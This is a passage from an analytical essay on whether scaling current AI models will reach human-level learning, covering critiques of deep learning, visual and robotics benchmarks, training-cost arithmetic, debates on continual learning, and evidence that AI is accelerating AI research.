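In 2016 Lake and colleagues only doubted that scaling would be enough. Marcus went further in a 2018 critique, listing ten limits of deep learning. He wrote that it transferred poorly to new problems, had no natural way to handle nested structures, and struggled to draw conclusions that a text doesn't state. These criticisms would not apply to a model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

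In 2022 Douglas Hofstadter, another cognitive scientist, published some of GPT-3's answers to absurd questions. When he and a colleague asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 gave a date. He concluded that it had no idea that it didn't know what it was talking about. By the following year he had largely changed his mind about such systems.

Marcus could fairly reply, about the proof, that he wanted neural networks to work with symbolic programs and that Lean is one. But Claude learned to use Lean through training, without anyone building in the innate structure that Marcus also recommended.

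Some of his other complaints are still accurate. He said deep learning needs a lot of data, that its answers can't be fully trusted, and that it assumes a stable world. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from July 2026, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It is still unclear whether more scaling will remove these weaknesses too.

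### Counting coffee mugs

*Humanity's First Exam* contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly at the first attempt. When they had to answer every variant correctly on every attempt, their average fell to 85.8 per cent, and the best model reached 92.4. These models solved every group at least some of the time, so they were able to answer the questions but did so inconsistently.

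Small error rates add up in long jobs. If a model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time (0.97^20). A good agent can check its work and correct some of these mistakes, but this is harder if it can't detect them.

Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers in the exam, and longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on the 2,876 questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), which cover seven kinds of visual task that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) traces 8,573 failures by 24 models to their causes. Misperceiving something visible caused 53 per cent of the failures, failing to infer something hidden (such as a person's intention) caused 41 per cent, and faulty abstract reasoning caused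 only 5 per cent. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason.

The test writers looked for questions that models get wrong, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues required only that a majority of people could do each task, so people might not get full marks for consistency either. But the models' shared mistakes suggest a common cause, perhaps in how they learn to see. ZWM learned to pick out objects after training on a few hundred hours of children's video, so a better training objective might help. Companies could also write many more visual exercises, which is how they have dealt with other weaknesses.

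### A robot and a bottle cap

Until recently, robotics looked like one of the best examples of scaling's limits. In RoboDojo, a model uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8, but Fable 5.2 scored 64.9, more than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Fable 5.2 has also used real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks it never explicitly trained the model on, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, which also quotes an employee's prediction that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too".

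*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) helps explain the progress. With older versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, basic visual mistakes, such as taking an upside-down cup for an upright one, spoiled 12 to 24 per cent of trials. A newer version made them in 3.2 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol made none. The older versions also got the geometry wrong in about half to four-fifths of their calculations, for instance by converting positions between the camera's and the robot's points of view in the wrong direction. General improvements in vision and programming therefore carry over to robots.

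This weakens Patel's argument that robots lag because AI learns too inefficiently from demonstrations. A model that can work out the movements can sometimes do without demonstrations. But a person who practises unscrewing caps becomes quicker and is still quick a month later, and a RoboDojo score doesn't measure whether a model can learn this way.

### Paying for training once

Perhaps it doesn't matter how much data a model needs. A company has to train it only once and can then run any number of copies:

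cost per use = cost of training ÷ number of uses + cost of running the model

If teaching a model one skill costs $10 million and the skill is used a billion times, the training costs one cent per use. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel accepts this argument for common tasks. A person who had to read all the public code on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would reach retirement age with most of it unread, and even a trained programmer could work on only one project at a time. A model can read it all in one training run and then work on millions of projects.

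The same reasoning applies to data. A model trained on 4 × 10^13 tokens has had as much text as 200,000 adults encounter combined. If a company runs 200,000 copies of it at once, the model has used no more text per worker than people do. On this view, the million-fold gap that Patel describes compares individual learners, so it is a poor guide to how much data is needed to educate a workforce.

The argument is weaker when there are few uses. If only 1,000 people ever need the skill, training costs $10,000 per use, and it would usually be cheaper to hire a person. A skill that goes out of date has the same problem, because the company has to recover its costs before the next change. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that most jobs involve many skills specific to one company, and that people underrate how many.

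For other tasks, companies can't buy the data. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a third essay by Patel, points out that reinforcement learning works best when a model can repeat the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to their own copy of a piece of software. But Amazon would block them if they all practised buying the same thing from its site, and Patel thinks this is one reason AI has been slow to learn to use websites. Companies can build imitation websites, but not imitation elections. Someone who starts a business or fights a court case may wait months or years for the result, and can't go back to find out which decision made the difference.

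AI companies are betting that practice on millions of tasks that computers can check will produce a general ability to handle the rest. Patel calls this an open question. The robot results are some evidence that such practice works, but Hong's test suggests that it hasn't yet fully produced that general ability.

### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Patel is worrying about the wrong thing. He compares the search for human-like learning to the career mistake of working on your weaknesses instead of your strengths. The brain proves that such learning is possible, but not that it is affordable or that it would lead to the most useful AI. Language models are already transforming a lot of work, and he would rather improve them than wait for a scientific breakthrough that might not come.

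In his 2025 essay *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he compares today's language models to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. He says the industry is no longer trying to build a bird and wants to turn that aeroplane into a Boeing 737 as fast as possible. He expects language models to eventually learn continually, though not in the way people do, and thinks companies will achieve this by scaling the systems they have.

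This seems sound as advice to a company, since a business that can sell coding agents now has little reason to stop and study infants. But Lambert also says that general AI doesn't require replacing people and that replacing them may not be desirable, so he is partly answering a different question. Human-level AI, as defined at the start, has to pick up an unfamiliar job as a person would. Patel replied that studying the differences between people and models helps show what is still missing, even if the companies are right to keep scaling. He added that an AI which combined human sample efficiency with a computer's speed and ability to copy itself would be far more powerful than either.

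### Six months on the job

Many researchers think the most important missing ability is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its release and retains what it learns. At present, a model loses what it learned in a session when the session ends. According to Snorkel AI, a programmer understands roughly how a project fits together after a task or two, while a coding agent rereads the files for each task.

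One solution is to make sessions longer. Patel calculates what this would take for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. During a session, the model stores 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token. Its 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold what it learned from 15 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 0.075 bits per token. So a session stores 35 million times as much per token as training does.

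New employees often take six months to become useful, which is about 1,000 working hours. An hour of video is around a million tokens, so holding 1,000 hours in working memory would take 320 terabytes, as much as 4,000 H100s have. Newer designs need less memory, and a model could read documents instead of watching video, but it would still have to compress its experience.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that, for most practical purposes, a model can use notes and longer sessions instead of changing its parameters. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the instrument and the notes to the next beginner. Results on ARC-AGI-3 give some support to both views. With only its own notes, GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models, but it did better still when it could keep all its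 earlier reasoning.

Byrnes raises a deeper objection in the discussion below *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He says that a model with fixed parameters can only choose among the hypotheses its training has made available, and that a longer session doesn't add any. If he is right, notes will work well for a new company's procedures but badly for a new science.

### Putting the lesson into the parameters

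Changing a model's parameters after every job is difficult because new learning tends to overwrite old learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the brain avoids this by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, and the neocortex, which changes slowly. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus.

Patel describes a method called on-policy self-distillation that might help. Two copies of the same model attempt a task, but only one of them, the teacher, remembers an earlier session. Training makes the other copy's predictions more like the teacher's:

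loss = average distance between P(next token | task) and P(next token | task, session)

Suppose the model learned during the session that a client wants its invoices in euros. At the currency on the next invoice, the teacher gives "euros" a probability of 95 per cent, and the copy without the memory gives it 10 per cent. Training raises the 10 per cent and leaves most of the rest alone, since the two copies already make similar predictions there. No one has to supply a reward, and the model gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. But training can only make permanent what the model learned during the session.

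Patel also suggests a model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there, as EfficientZero V2 does with Atari games. Sutton would probably object. He and his former student Khurram Javed, with whom he founded a company called Oak Lab, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from the world itself. Sutton says the overwriting problem is "totally curable".

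People who think continual learning is the bottleneck disagree about these proposals. If self-distillation works, companies can add it to their existing models, and Lambert will have been largely right. If it doesn't, they may need the kind of learning algorithm that Byrnes thinks the brain has.

### Could AI find the method itself?

Another answer AI companies give to Patel is to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers work on sample efficiency. The plan needn't be circular, even though these researchers would lack the ability they were trying to create, because people can build machines that do things they can't do themselves, as the Wright brothers did with flight.

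There is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as before October 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. However, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

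METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows the effect on a single task in a smaller experiment. People had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

Neither result concerns sample efficiency. An AI that writes thousands of new practice tasks can speed up a company's progress without helping any model learn more from one example. Patel thinks most recent progress has come from more and better data. He points out that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and argues that competitors can copy data by questioning a public model but can't copy its training methods that way. His argument is suggestive, though methods also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs.

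Even so, research on sample efficiency should suit AI agents fairly well, because every experiment can use the same training text and the same test, and the result is a number. The largest training runs by Kim, Baron and their colleagues took about 10^20 FLOP, or two and a half days on one H100 at 45 per cent of its top speed. With 10,000 H100s, a company could test nearly 4,000 ideas a day in runs of that size.

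Small tests can mislead, however. Training on cellular automata seemed to help language models until Stern and colleagues chose better starting values. Agents that try thousands of ideas will find many such apparent improvements, and someone has to work out which are real. Small tests would also reject an idea that helps only very large networks, as Gwern's might, and the agents could miss one that works only in combination with others.

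There seems to be no public example yet of an AI system discovering a learning method nearly as sample-efficient as a child. If a system does discover one, other researchers could quickly check it by training a network with it on 100 million words. To be more than another small improvement, the method would have to beat the fivefold saving in data that Kim and colleagues expect from unlimited computation.
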